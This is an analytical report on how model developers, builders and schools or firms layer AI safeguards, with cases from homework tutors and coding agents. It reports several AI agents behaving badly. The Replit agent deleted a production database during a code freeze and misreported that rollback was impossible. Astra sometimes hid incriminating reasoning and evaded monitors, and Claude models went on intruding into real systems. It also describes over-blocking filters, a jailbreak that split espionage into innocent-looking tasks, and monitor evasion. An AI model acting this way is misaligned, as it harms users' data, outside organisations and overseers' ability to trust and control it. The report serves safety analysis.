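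Urquhart says that Aila exceeds the standards, but this is Oak's own assessment, and Aila has less to meet because pupils don't use it. For instance, the filtering standard requires products for pupils to take the conversation's context into account. Oak deliberately withholds that context from its moderation agent, which doesn't breach the standard because Aila isn't for pupils. A company that used the same agent in a tutor for pupils would need another check of the whole conversation.

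Under the standards, some requirements "need to be met further up the supply chain", but the company that deals directly with the school is responsible for assuring that this happens. For example, the tutor's resistance to jailbreaks depends partly on refusal training that only Anthropic can change, and whether anyone uses pupils' messages to train models depends partly on Anthropic's and AWS's terms. If a school asks about either, the tutor company can't simply refer the school to Anthropic. It needs evidence, such as the system card, the relevant contract terms and its own tests of the finished product.

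This rule gives schools one company to question, which should help when everyone in the chain thinks safety is someone else's job. But it doesn't give a small supplier more access to the model or more bargaining power. The standards also don't specify how much evidence is enough, so one company might commission tests while another forwards a link to a system card.

### How models respond to pupils without extra protection

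Later tests make Oak's doubts about relying on a model's own safeguards look reasonable. For *EduZone*, Park, Han and colleagues (2026) created 2,639 situations by combining common uses of AI by students and teachers, topics from American school curricula and 28 kinds of harm. In each, an attacking model played the student or teacher and pursued a hidden aim, such as getting an essay to hand in as the student's own work. The attack counted as a success if the tested model provided the harmful help, even with a warning attached.

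Attacks on the ten models succeeded 40.5% of the time on average. The rate was 11.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 55.7% for GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model behind Aila. Attacks using a single message succeeded 29.9% of the time, compared with 53.6% for conversations in which the attacker adapted to each reply.

The models were much worse at refusing to do schoolwork than at refusing conventionally harmful requests. Attempts to get help with student misconduct succeeded 80.3% of the time, and the models flatly refused only about 1% of them. The success rate was 92.5% for cheating in a test, compared with 33.8% for self-harm and 19.7% for sexual content. This is unsurprising, since developers train models to be helpful and an essay is harmless in most settings.

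The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the attacks, graded the replies and was also one of the ten models tested. Its grades agreed well with those of two human annotators, but on a smaller sample with six of the models, replacing Gemini with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker cut the average success rate from 41.0% to 21.8%. Some of the harms are also debatable, such as "excessive cognitive load", meaning material too dense or difficult for the learner. A keen pupil might reasonably ask for such material.

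*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) focuses on whether a tutor harms learning. Suppose a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks, "Is x = 2?" A good tutor would suggest putting 2 into the equation to see whether it works, while a bad one would say that x is 5 and show every step. The second reply is correct and clear, but it leaves the student with nothing to do.

The researchers sorted such failures into 11 types and tested 11 models without added filters on mathematics, physics and chemistry. They used 3,135 single questions and 2,820 longer conversations in which the student gradually pushed the tutor towards bad teaching. Three other models judged the replies by majority vote.

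One type of failure, harm to the "pedagogical relationship", includes too much trust in the AI, loss of independence and emotional attachment. It appeared in 17.7% of replies to single questions and 77.8% of the longer conversations. A builder that tested its tutor only with single questions would miss most of it. However, the conversations used different questions and were designed to become more demanding, so their length may not explain the whole difference.

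Choosing a larger model wouldn't reliably solve the problem. Hazra and colleagues compared two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on single questions, across all 33 combinations of subject and harm. The larger version, with ten times as many parameters, did better on 17 and worse on 14. It also gave away the answer in 37.9% of its chemistry replies. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was clearly better than the rest on some measures. The paper states that every model exceeded a 60% harm rate on at least five types of harm in single questions, but in its table GPT-5-mini did so on only three.

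Hazra and colleagues also cite recent randomised trials in which AI tutoring matched or beat active-learning lessons in short-term gains, particularly when the system guided students step by step. Their own test questions were all meant to provoke bad teaching, so the failure rates don't measure how often an ordinary lesson goes wrong.

### Stronger prompts and school-specific filters

A builder can improve on the bare model mainly by writing a better system prompt or adding a filter. Park and colleagues tried both on a sample of 260 situations. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded, averaged over the ten models.

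| Added protection | All harms | Harmful content | Academic misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 31.5% | 53.8% |
| Prompt: "You are a teaching assistant" | 37.9% | 28.4% | 48.0% |
| Prompt with safety instructions and a list of educational harms | 23.0% | 14.1% | 32.5% |
| ShieldGemma with its standard rules | 35.6% | 20.8% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3Guard with its standard rules | 23.5% | 6.4% | 39.9% |
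| ShieldGemma with educational rules | 11.7% | 3.3% | 16.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard with educational rules | 16.2% | 2.1% | 12.2% |

ShieldGemma's standard rules did nothing to reduce academic misconduct because none of them covers it. When given rules written for schools, the filter stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A tutoring company that installs a general filter without changing its categories therefore protects pupils mainly from the harms that the underlying model already handles best.

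The results probably overstate how well the school-specific filters would work in practice. The filters' rules used the same definitions of harm that Park and colleagues had used to generate the attacks, and real pupils will think of things those definitions don't cover. Attacks that adapted over several turns also still worked fairly often. With its educational rules, ShieldGemma let through 28.0% of them, compared with 3.6% of single-message attacks.

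How much a prompt helps depends on the model, as in OpenAI's tests on office tasks. The most detailed prompt reduced successful attacks on Gemma 4 12B from 19.7% to 3.3%, but those on InternVL3.5 8B only from 50.9% to 43.4%.

A tool can respond to a flagged message without blocking it. *EGS* (Fei, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to turn risky questions into safer lessons. A classifier first estimates the probability that a pupil's message is harmful. The system blocks the message if the probability is above 0.92 and passes it to the model unchanged if it is 0.04 or below. For anything in between, a second classifier chooses one of seven topics, such as bullying or dangerous substances, and the system adds instructions on how to answer that kind of question, or a general safety instruction if no topic fits. A final classifier checks the reply and stops it if any part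 looks harmful.

EGS made models refuse more constructively. On harmful prompts designed for schools, 97.87% of replies with EGS refused, explained the danger and offered a safe alternative, compared with 63.07% from a model that had only a general safety prompt. EGS also cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak method from 74.25% to 6.23%.

But a stricter grading method counted clear refusals in only 63.87% of the replies with EGS, up from 32.67% without it, and gave 35.60% of the replies the worst possible score. Fei and colleagues present this as confirmation that EGS works, and the improvement is large. I would still be reluctant to tell a school that the system handles 98% of harmful requests well when another grader gave more than a third of the replies its worst score.

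### What the protection costs ordinary lessons

These papers contain less evidence on how much the filters interfere with legitimate teaching. Park and colleagues don't report how often their filters block harmless requests, so a filter that blocked everything would have ranked first in their table. ShieldGemma's educational version ran a separate check for each of the 28 harms and blocked a message if any check flagged it. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, and the errors were independent, the system would block about a quarter of harmless messages.

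Fei and colleagues come closer to measuring this drawback. On XSTest, a set of questions designed to catch excessive caution, EGS had an F1 score of 0.904, compared with 0.951 for Qwen3Guard. They attribute the gap to deliberately stricter standards for children. However, an F1 score doesn't show how many legitimate questions EGS interfered with, and neither can their school benchmark, EduGuardBench, because all 801 of its prompts are harmful.

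In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for urban horror stories, and the unprotected model began to tell some. With EGS, it replied that such stories can cause anxiety or disturb sleep, and suggested talking to a trusted adult if the user felt low. That reply might suit a frightened eight-year-old, but it would be useless to a fourteen-year-old writing a ghost story for English homework.

The researchers removed or weakened keywords such as "hate speech" and "commit crimes" after finding that these would catch legitimate questions, such as what happens to teenagers who break the law. They acknowledge that EGS may still block harmless discussion of sensitive subjects. They say EGS works well in a live product, but give no figures from that use.

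Aila's refusal to plan a lesson on self-harm has a similar drawback for Oak. I think this is tolerable in a planning tool because the teacher knows what is missing and can find it elsewhere. But a pupil whose question is refused may not realise that it was reasonable, and may conclude that they shouldn't ask about puberty or genocide.

### Harms that a content filter can't see

A content filter can detect bomb-making instructions from the text alone, but it can't determine from the text alone whether the answer "x = 5" helps or harms a pupil. That depends on whether the pupil has already tried the problem, and whether the teacher wanted practice or only a quick check. Park and colleagues' results show that a filter with suitable rules can catch a pupil who openly asks for an essay to hand in. But it would need to read the entire conversation to recognise that an innocent-looking request for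 feedback is the last of five that together produce the whole essay.

The builder is in the best position to keep pupils from handing over their thinking, because it controls the steps of the lesson. It can design the tutor to ask for a first attempt, record whether the pupil made one, and release the solution in stages. The Department for Education expects products for pupils to detect and report when a learner hands over the thinking, for instance by pasting in an answer or clicking to reveal a solution. But software will struggle to judge whether an attempt was genuine, since a pupil can type any number and wait for the next hint. The pupil can also get the essay from a different chatbot at home, and no safeguard in the tutor will detect that. A teacher who asks the pupil to explain the work has a better chance of noticing either problem.

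A pupil's dependence on the tutor, like that of the lonely pupil it reassures every evening, shows only in patterns of use, such as repeated greetings, reluctance to end a session or growing disclosures about family life. The builder can find these patterns in its logs if it keeps the logs long enough and links each pupil's sessions. Anthropic receives no messages through Bedrock, so it can't look for them. Under the standards, the product should notify the school's safeguarding lead about worrying patterns and give teachers reports on each pupil's emotional engagement without revealing exactly what the pupil wrote.

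The builder can spot that a pupil talks to the tutor every night, but only someone at the school is likely to know that the pupil's best friend has just moved away. Alerts from the tutor help only if a member of staff has time to read them and speak to the child. If too many are false alarms, staff will probably stop reading them.

Developers and independent evaluators can contribute before any of this happens. A developer can train a model to offer hints and encourage pupils to seek help from other people, which would benefit every tutor built on it. An evaluator can run long simulated lessons, as Hazra and colleagues did, to find out whether a tutor gives away the answer after six requests. Neither can tell whether a particular child is learning less or becoming lonely. The builder and the school would have to follow real pupils over time to find that out, and none of these studies did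 so.

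## How are the layers arranged in a coding assistant?

A coding assistant writes code that a company may run for years, and some assistants also run commands themselves. They seldom write anything offensive, whereas the homework tutor's most visible failures are replies that a child shouldn't read. The usual harms from a coding assistant are a security flaw in the code, a command that destroys data, or a customer who uses the assistant to attack somebody else. A filter built to find hate or self-harm would probably miss all of these.

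GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, documents the protections in its coding assistant, Copilot, in some detail. Copilot includes a chat assistant and a cloud agent that changes a project's code by itself. GitHub is the builder, several developers supply the models, and the customer's organisation is the deployer. For example, a firm that runs a booking site for dentists might ask the agent to add a page where patients can see their invoices.

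### Filters on the conversation

GitHub promises less content filtering than a school would want from a tutor. According to GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot Chat, the product at times "may include" a filter for harmful prompts and replies. That is tolerable in a tool meant only for coding questions, but GitHub doesn't explain when the filter is off.

GitHub tests the chat assistant for hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, reuse of protected material, jailbreaks and vulnerable code. It runs these tests with its safeguards in place, so they assess the product rather than the model alone. The card contains no scores. Before a new model can move towards release, it must match existing models on measures such as tasks completed, tokens used and speed, but the card mentions no minimum standard for secure code. A review board then makes the final decision.

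A customer can also connect a model of its choice to Copilot Chat. GitHub may still filter the replies, but the customer must judge whether the model is safe enough. Even then, some of the agent's actions may use GitHub's built-in models, so a customer that tests only the model it chose hasn't tested the whole product.

Another filter compares Copilot's suggestions with publicly available code. Depending on the customer's settings, it blocks a match or shows the source and licence. This mainly protects the customer against copyright trouble, since whether code is original doesn't determine whether it is secure. GitHub accepts legal responsibility only if the customer blocks matches, according to Microsoft's *Explore contractual protections in GitHub Copilot and disabling matching public code*.

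### Checks on the code

The checks that matter most for the invoice page examine the code itself. GitHub introduced them for the Copilot agent in October 2025, in GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025). They work as follows:

- CodeQL, a code analysis tool, looks for security flaws, such as a form that passes a visitor's text straight to the database.
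- A second tool checks any outside software packages that the agent has added. It looks for known malware and for flaws rated high or critical on a standard severity scale.
- Secret scanning looks for access keys and similar credentials that the agent has left in the code.
- Copilot code review, which is itself an AI tool, gives a second opinion on the result.

If a check finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before asking a person to review the work. It doesn't always succeed, and the checks don't cover every problem. The package check ignores medium-severity flaws and packages already in the project. The invoice page might also let any patient read another patient's invoice by changing a number in the web address. A scanner could easily miss this because the code may not state who is allowed to see which invoice, but a reviewer who knows the product is more likely to notice it.

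GitHub supplies these checks free and turns them on by default, but the customer's repository administrators, who manage a project's settings, can turn each one off. *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026) gives the example of turning off CodeQL on a project where it takes a long time. A team in a hurry therefore has a reason to disable a check that it needs. According to *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026), GitHub extended CodeQL, the package check and secret scanning in June 2026 to Claude and OpenAI's Codex when they work in customers' projects. A customer that switches to one of these agents therefore keeps these protections.

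GitHub describes the checks in its guide to the agent's risks but gives no rate of misses or false alarms, so it is harder to establish how many flaws get through. The dental firm could estimate its own rates by planting known flaws in a test project. If it planted 50, the scans found 30 and reviewers found 5 of the other 20, the remaining 15, or 30%, would have reached patients. The firm should plant errors like the invoice one as well as textbook flaws, or the result will overstate how well the scanner works. To estimate the rate of false alarms, it should also count the warnings on sound code.

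GitHub leaves the final judgement on the code to the customer. It pays bounties to people who report security faults in its products, but it rejects reports that the agent proposed insecure code, because a human is supposed to review that code. A report would qualify if it showed the agent's changes reaching a protected part of the project without the required review.

### Limits on what an agent can do

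Once an agent can run commands, the builder also has to limit the damage a bad command can do. The simplest protection is to ask the user first. In Windows Terminal, a program for typing commands, Copilot only suggests a command, and the user has to insert and run it. In agent mode in a code editor, the model can plan several steps and run commands as it goes.

A busy programmer may approve frequent permission requests without reading them. Codex therefore offers auto-review, which assesses actions that need extra permissions before they run and can block destructive ones. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), customers can adapt the review policy to their own work. They can instead choose a full-access mode, though OpenAI strongly encourages its cybersecurity customers not to.

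Auto-review works only if the agent accepts a refusal. OpenAI tested this by starting models just after auto-review had blocked an action. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the block. However, it sometimes looked for a way around a barrier in the office test described earlier, so a customer shouldn't treat the auto-review result as a reason to give the agent wider permissions.

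Isolation protects against agents that ignore a refusal. By default, Copilot's cloud agent works behind a firewall that lets it reach GitHub and a recommended list of sites for downloading packages. GitHub says this reduces the risk of the agent leaking code, whether through odd behaviour or malicious instructions. According to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), a customer's central administrators have been able to impose one firewall policy on every project since April 2026. Otherwise, each project has its own setting, so one team at the dental firm could switch its firewall off.

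GitHub also restricts what the agent can read and write. It removes hidden text from requests and withholds comments by people who don't have permission to change the project, which makes prompt injection harder. The agent can save its work only to one branch, a separate line of changes that doesn't affect the main project until someone merges it.

Finally, a person has to review and merge the agent's work. Neither the agent nor the person who asked for the changes can approve them. The restriction on the requester supports a setting that requires an approval before any merge, so a small firm that hasn't turned the setting on may have no second person check the work. Automated workflows, which might test or publish the site, also wait for a person's approval unless the customer lets them run without it.

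| Protection | Who supplies it | Who can loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and misuse classifiers | Model developer | Model developer, sometimes for approved customers |
| Content filter in Copilot Chat | GitHub | GitHub doesn't specify |
| Public code matching | GitHub | Customer |
| Security scans of new code | GitHub | Customer's repository administrators |
| Auto-review in Codex | OpenAI, here also the builder | Customer |
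| Firewall | GitHub | Customer's central or repository administrators |
| Single-branch access | GitHub | GitHub |
| Approval of workflows | GitHub | Customer |
| Human review | Customer's staff, under GitHub's rules | Customer, through its approval settings |

The customer has far more control here than a school has over a tutor. This is reasonable for a firm with experienced programmers, who may have good reasons to change a default. But two firms using the same assistant can end up with very different protection, and the dentists who buy the booking site can't tell how much protection their firm has.

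### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes software from plain descriptions. On about the ninth day, the agent deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. It could do so because only an instruction protected the database. According to SaaStr, the database contained records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

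Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and says he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. It then wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that the rollback worked when Lemkin tried it.

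The agent also admitted to a "catastrophic failure on my part" (Fortune, 2025) and attributed its commands to panic. This explanation is poor evidence of the cause, because a model that can invent a fact about backups can also invent a motive.

The product allowed all this because it used the same database for previews, testing and live data, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains, and the agent could change it directly. Replit had no setting to enforce a code freeze and no mode for discussing plans without risking changes. The agent also couldn't consult Replit's documentation on rollbacks, which may be why it gave Lemkin the wrong answer.

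Lemkin's configuration offered no protection either. His freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and he had assumed that the testing and live databases were separate. An experienced engineer might have checked, but Replit advertised its service to people with no coding skills, so it could hardly expect every customer to know to check.

A content filter would have been little help, because programmers routinely use the command that deletes a table when they work with test data. Whether the command does harm depends on which database receives it, and Replit was in the best position to control that.

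Most of this account comes from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion "unacceptable". He announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollbacks and a planning-only mode. In September, Replit (2025) added a setting with four levels of autonomy for the agent.

Replit now says in its documentation that the agent can't modify the production database and can read only a copy of it. When a user publishes a new version, Replit flags database changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves. The user can first test these changes on a temporary copy of the live system.

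Separating the databases is the most convincing of these fixes because it works even when the model ignores an instruction. The planning mode is weaker because, as Lemkin points out, it doesn't enforce a freeze once the agent returns to work. Users can also approve a harmful change. If they rename a column and don't confirm the rename when Replit asks, they lose the column's data. Some apps store their data with another company, where Replit's restriction on its own production database may not protect it.

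### What only the model developer can see

Replit could prevent its agent from deleting live data by changing its own product. Any one builder would find it harder to stop a customer who spreads misuse over many innocent-looking requests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such a case, which the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target roughly 30 organisations. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

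The operators claimed that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

A filter that examines one message would find what looked like a routine request from a security tester. Blocking such requests would also block many real testers. Monitoring across a whole account can use other evidence, such as how many organisations the work concerns, how long it continues and whether requests arrive faster than a person could type them. In this campaign, they arrived at a rate of several operations per second. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because it was sustained.

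Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the operation across accounts, banned the accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. None of the targets could have done this, because each could see only the activity on its own network. A builder could at best have connected the accounts of its own customers. But Anthropic sees only the use of Claude, so a group that divided its work among several developers' models would be harder to recognise.

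Monitoring of this kind takes time to work, and here some intrusions succeeded before Anthropic stopped the campaign. The report is also Anthropic's own account of its success, so it can't show how many similar campaigns the company missed. Anthropic receives no messages on Bedrock, so Amazon or the builder would have to notice the pattern there.

OpenAI also monitors Astra for cases where the agent exceeds its authority even though the user has done nothing wrong. Classifiers check the model's written reasoning and actions, and can stop a task. OpenAI reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

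That improvement may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Either would cause a monitor that relies on the reasoning to raise fewer flags. The model probably has improved, because OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which testers told the model to evade monitors, and Astra also behaved better in its other tests. A builder still has reason to set its own limits on the agent's permissions.

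### Restricted cyber functions and the makers of security tools

A developer can't give people advanced security functions just because they claim to be defenders, as the espionage group did. Real testers and impostors make much the same requests. OpenAI therefore vets users through its Daybreak programme, which gives approved people and organisations two levels of access, with conditions such as identity checks, monitoring and legal declarations. Daybreak Blue offers general models without the usual cyber classifiers, for defensive work. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI has trained specially for authorised security research and testing.

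OpenAI measured how often its models complied with requests for advanced work, such as developing ways to exploit a flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol complied 1.5% of the time with its classifiers on and 2.0% of the time with Daybreak Blue, which removes them. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber complied 95.0% of the time. Removing the classifiers made almost no difference on this test because Sol's refusal training was still in place. A company that builds a security tool on Daybreak Blue may therefore find that the model refuses most of the tool's hardest tasks.

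The gap remained with the next generation. When Astra launched, OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access for advanced security work, with Daybreak Blue to follow. In November 2026, it released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers. On one test, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused all of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

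Suppose a small company sells a tool that tests booking sites for weaknesses, and builds it on the ordinary version of Astra. OpenAI warns that its safeguards may stop legitimate work, including defensive security. If its misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. Through the API, the task stops, so the company has to design its tool to recover from a half-finished test and tell the client which parts of the site it didn't examine. Builders of ordinary coding assistants face a milder version of this problem, because OpenAI expects some interruptions to long-running tasks and to work not directly related to security.

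Approved partners have more freedom. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the security companies that can build the restricted models into products and services. Their customers receive the findings but cannot access the models directly. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes how Check Point, for example, uses the models to confirm which weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

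This arrangement transfers some of the developer's work to the partner. OpenAI expects partners to agree with the customer on the limits of each job and to review the findings before anyone acts on them. It also advises Daybreak users to keep the agent away from sensitive live systems and the open internet. These limits matter more when the model refuses less. In OpenAI's tests without a special prompt, GPT-6 Cyber avoided services outside the approved scope 99.93% of the time, up from 94.49% for its predecessor. It still failed about once in every 1,400 tests, so a firm that runs thousands of tests shouldn't rely on the model alone to stay within scope.

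Some security researchers object that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use openly available models with the protections removed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* attributes this complaint to reporting by TechCrunch. OpenAI's own figures support the complaint for advanced testing, but they don't show that Daybreak Blue is inadequate for the work OpenAI mainly recommends it for, such as reviewing code, responding to attacks and checking that a repair works.

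The rules may also favour established security companies, which can sell a service that an unapproved competitor can't build on the same models. How thoroughly a supplier can test the dental firm's invoice page may now depend on a decision by OpenAI. The firm can ask which models the supplier has permission to use, and what the supplier's tool does when a model refuses a request.

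## Does adding layers make the product safer?

The homework tutor can have three runtime safeguards: a filter on what the pupil types, the model's refusal training, and a filter on the reply. The argument for having all three, known as defence in depth, is that every safeguard misses something, but each can catch some of what the others miss.

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers are adopting a strategy of combining safeguards in training, at release and in later monitoring to limit the effect of any single failure. The 2026 edition compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. Each slice has holes, but a stack has no hole all the way through if the holes are in different places.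 The 2026 edition concludes that layered safeguards will be necessary, along with better detection tools and stronger institutions, according to CADE's summary, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

How much a second slice helps depends on whether its holes line up with those in the first.

### The same miss rates can give 0.1% or 5%

Suppose each of the tutor's three safeguards misses 10% of harmful cases. If the misses are independent, a miss by one safeguard makes a miss by the next no more likely. The second then misses 10% of what the first let through, and the third misses 10% of the remainder:

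0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of harmful cases defeat all three safeguards for the same reason, perhaps because pupils use slang that none of the safeguards recognises. This is a common-cause failure. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, so it looks as good as before when the builder tests it alone. If m is its miss rate on the other 95% of cases, then:

0.05 + 0.95 × m = 0.10, so m = 0.05/0.95, or about 0.0526

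If the misses on those other cases are independent, the share of harmful cases that gets past all three safeguards is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ = 0.0501, or about 5%

That is fifty times the first figure. If the tutor receives 100 harmful messages a day, one gets through every ten days in the first example and five get through every day in the second.

A builder can find out which example its product resembles by testing each safeguard on the cases the others missed. If the safeguards fail independently, the second misses 10% of the cases the first missed. In the common-cause example, the second misses 53% of them, and the third misses 95% of the cases that got past the first two. A hundred such cases would easily show the difference between 10% and 53%. Testing only the whole product takes much more work, because a builder would need about 3,000 harmful prompts without a failure to support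 a claimed failure rate of 0.1%.

A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would leave the total at about 5%. A much worse safeguard that missed half of all harmful cases would cut the total to 2.5%, if its misses were unrelated to the slang. A teacher who knows the slang and reads a sample of conversations might therefore add more protection than another good classifier.

Extra safeguards also block more harmless messages. If each of the three wrongly blocks 1% of them, independently of the others, together they block almost 3%, or about 2,970 of the tutor's 99,900 harmless messages a day. In the common-cause example, going from one safeguard to three stops five more harmful messages a day and blocks nearly 2,000 more harmless ones. The three block fewer harmless messages in total if they tend to block the same ones.

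Evaluations and audits don't belong in this multiplication, because messages don't pass through them. Suppose an evaluator has a 60% chance of finding the slang problem, and the builder, if told, fixes it so that the safeguards handle slang as well as anything else. The tutor then has a 60% chance of letting through about 0.015% of harmful cases and a 40% chance of still letting through 5%. The average is about 2%, but the tutor's actual miss rate will be one of those two figures. If the builder ignores the finding, the rate stays at 5% however good the evaluator was.

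### Why safeguards share weaknesses

A builder may use the same base model to write the tutor's replies and to check them. If the model doesn't recognise a slang term for self-harm when it answers a pupil, it probably won't recognise the term when it checks the answer. Models from different companies can have the same gap because their developers train them on much of the same public text.

Refusal training and standard filters can also share a definition of harm that doesn't cover writing a pupil's essay for them. The same misleading text may reach more than one safeguard, which is why Oak hides the teacher's request from Aila's moderation agent.

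When many builders use the same moderation service, their products all have the same gaps in that layer, even if each product's other protections work well. If the service's owner upgrades its classifier and the new version misses a certain kind of message, every product's filter starts missing it on the same day. Someone who finds a wording that gets past the filter in one product can then try it in the others.

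### How much errors overlap

Researchers have measured this overlap mostly in models that answer questions or judge other models' work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used multiple-choice questions and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The errors were correlated, and substantially more so for accurate models and for models with the same developer or base architecture. A builder that switches to a more accurate judge may therefore get fewer errors but more overlap between the judge's errors and those of the model it is judging.

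The evidence is mixed on whether using a judge from another company helps. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested AI judges on collections of human preferences, judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. The two papers used different tasks, which may explain why their results differ. A builder can reasonably try a judge from another company, but it should measure the overlap in errors before relying on that judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges whose errors are correlated, though no fixed rule for combining verdicts worked best for every pattern of shared error.

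Even adding a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of AI judge, at grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and chaining the two kinds of judge brought only small gains. A second decision model, from another company, showed a similar pattern. Some of these shared errors may reflect unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters, so the AI judges weren't necessarily wrong every time.

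For stacked safeguards, Park and colleagues' tests with school topics are more directly relevant. They published the success rate of attacks on models with and without a filter. Dividing one by the other gives a rough estimate of how many attacks that had beaten a model's refusal training also got past the filter:

| Filter | All harms | Harmful content | Academic misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, standard rules | 85% | 66% | 100% |
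| Qwen3Guard, standard rules | 56% | 20% | 74% |
| ShieldGemma, educational rules | 28% | 10% | 31% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, educational rules | 39% | 7% | 23% |

When the filters used their standard rules, the attacks they missed overlapped most with those the models missed in the academic misconduct category. Giving ShieldGemma educational rules reduced the overlap more than replacing it with Qwen3Guard did, but those rules had an advantage because they matched the definitions on which the attacks were based.

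A second safeguard can also look almost useless because the first is so strict. In OpenAI's tests of advanced cybersecurity requests, the classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to add almost nothing to the model's refusal training. But those tests didn't measure what happens when someone gets past the refusal training, and the classifiers may still matter a great deal then.

### When each party counts on another

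The arithmetic so far depends on each safeguard working as well after another is added. But a builder might loosen its filter because the developer already has classifiers, and the developer might leave school-specific harms to the builder.

Adding layers still helps if each party becomes a little less careful. If three independent safeguards each miss 20% of problems instead of 10%, the share that all three miss rises from 0.1% to 0.8%, still far below the 10% that one careful safeguard would miss. But if each misses more than about 46%, the product would be safer with a single safeguard that misses 10%. At 50% each, for example, the three together miss 12.5%. Extra layers can therefore make a product less safe, but only if the parties become very careless, or if they become somewhat less careful and the safeguards share weaknesses.

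The interviews Brown cites, in which AI practitioners saw harms as somebody else's job, suggest that the danger is real. Anthropic has since described a more concrete example in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company admits that in some cybersecurity tests it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". It had turned off its usual cyber safeguards to measure what its models could do, so safety depended mainly on the configuration of a test environment that another company ran.

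People can also become less careful when software checks their work, or when they check its output. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* cites early findings that dependence on AI tools encourages automation bias, a tendency to trust a system's output despite signs that it is wrong. A teacher who sees no warning on an Aila lesson might take that as approval and only skim the lesson.

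The opposite mistake is to ignore the software's warnings. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. This may have happened because Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could review them, rather than because staff relied on other checks. If a builder's team can't keep up with two sources of alerts, adding a third may lead to the same problem.

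### The tests at Irregular

Safety tests can cause harm. Irregular, a security company, tests models' hacking abilities for leading AI developers. In spring 2026, several models in its tests gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude gaining access to a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's live data. Another incident affected 15 outside systems.

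Irregular had built the test environment, and Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but internet access was on. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew that access was on. It accepts that both could have checked the connections beforehand, monitored the tests live and read the records more thoroughly.

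The misunderstanding weakened two safeguards at once by removing the barrier around the test and giving Claude a reason to treat real targets as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a system was real. Claude Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, but then reasoned that it wasn't. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

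Neither Irregular nor the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the incidents. Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident. Six of those runs, about one in 23,500, were involved. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that such events usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of steps. They were also hard to spot because a hacking test includes many legitimate attacks, which ordinary monitoring tools flag as suspicious.

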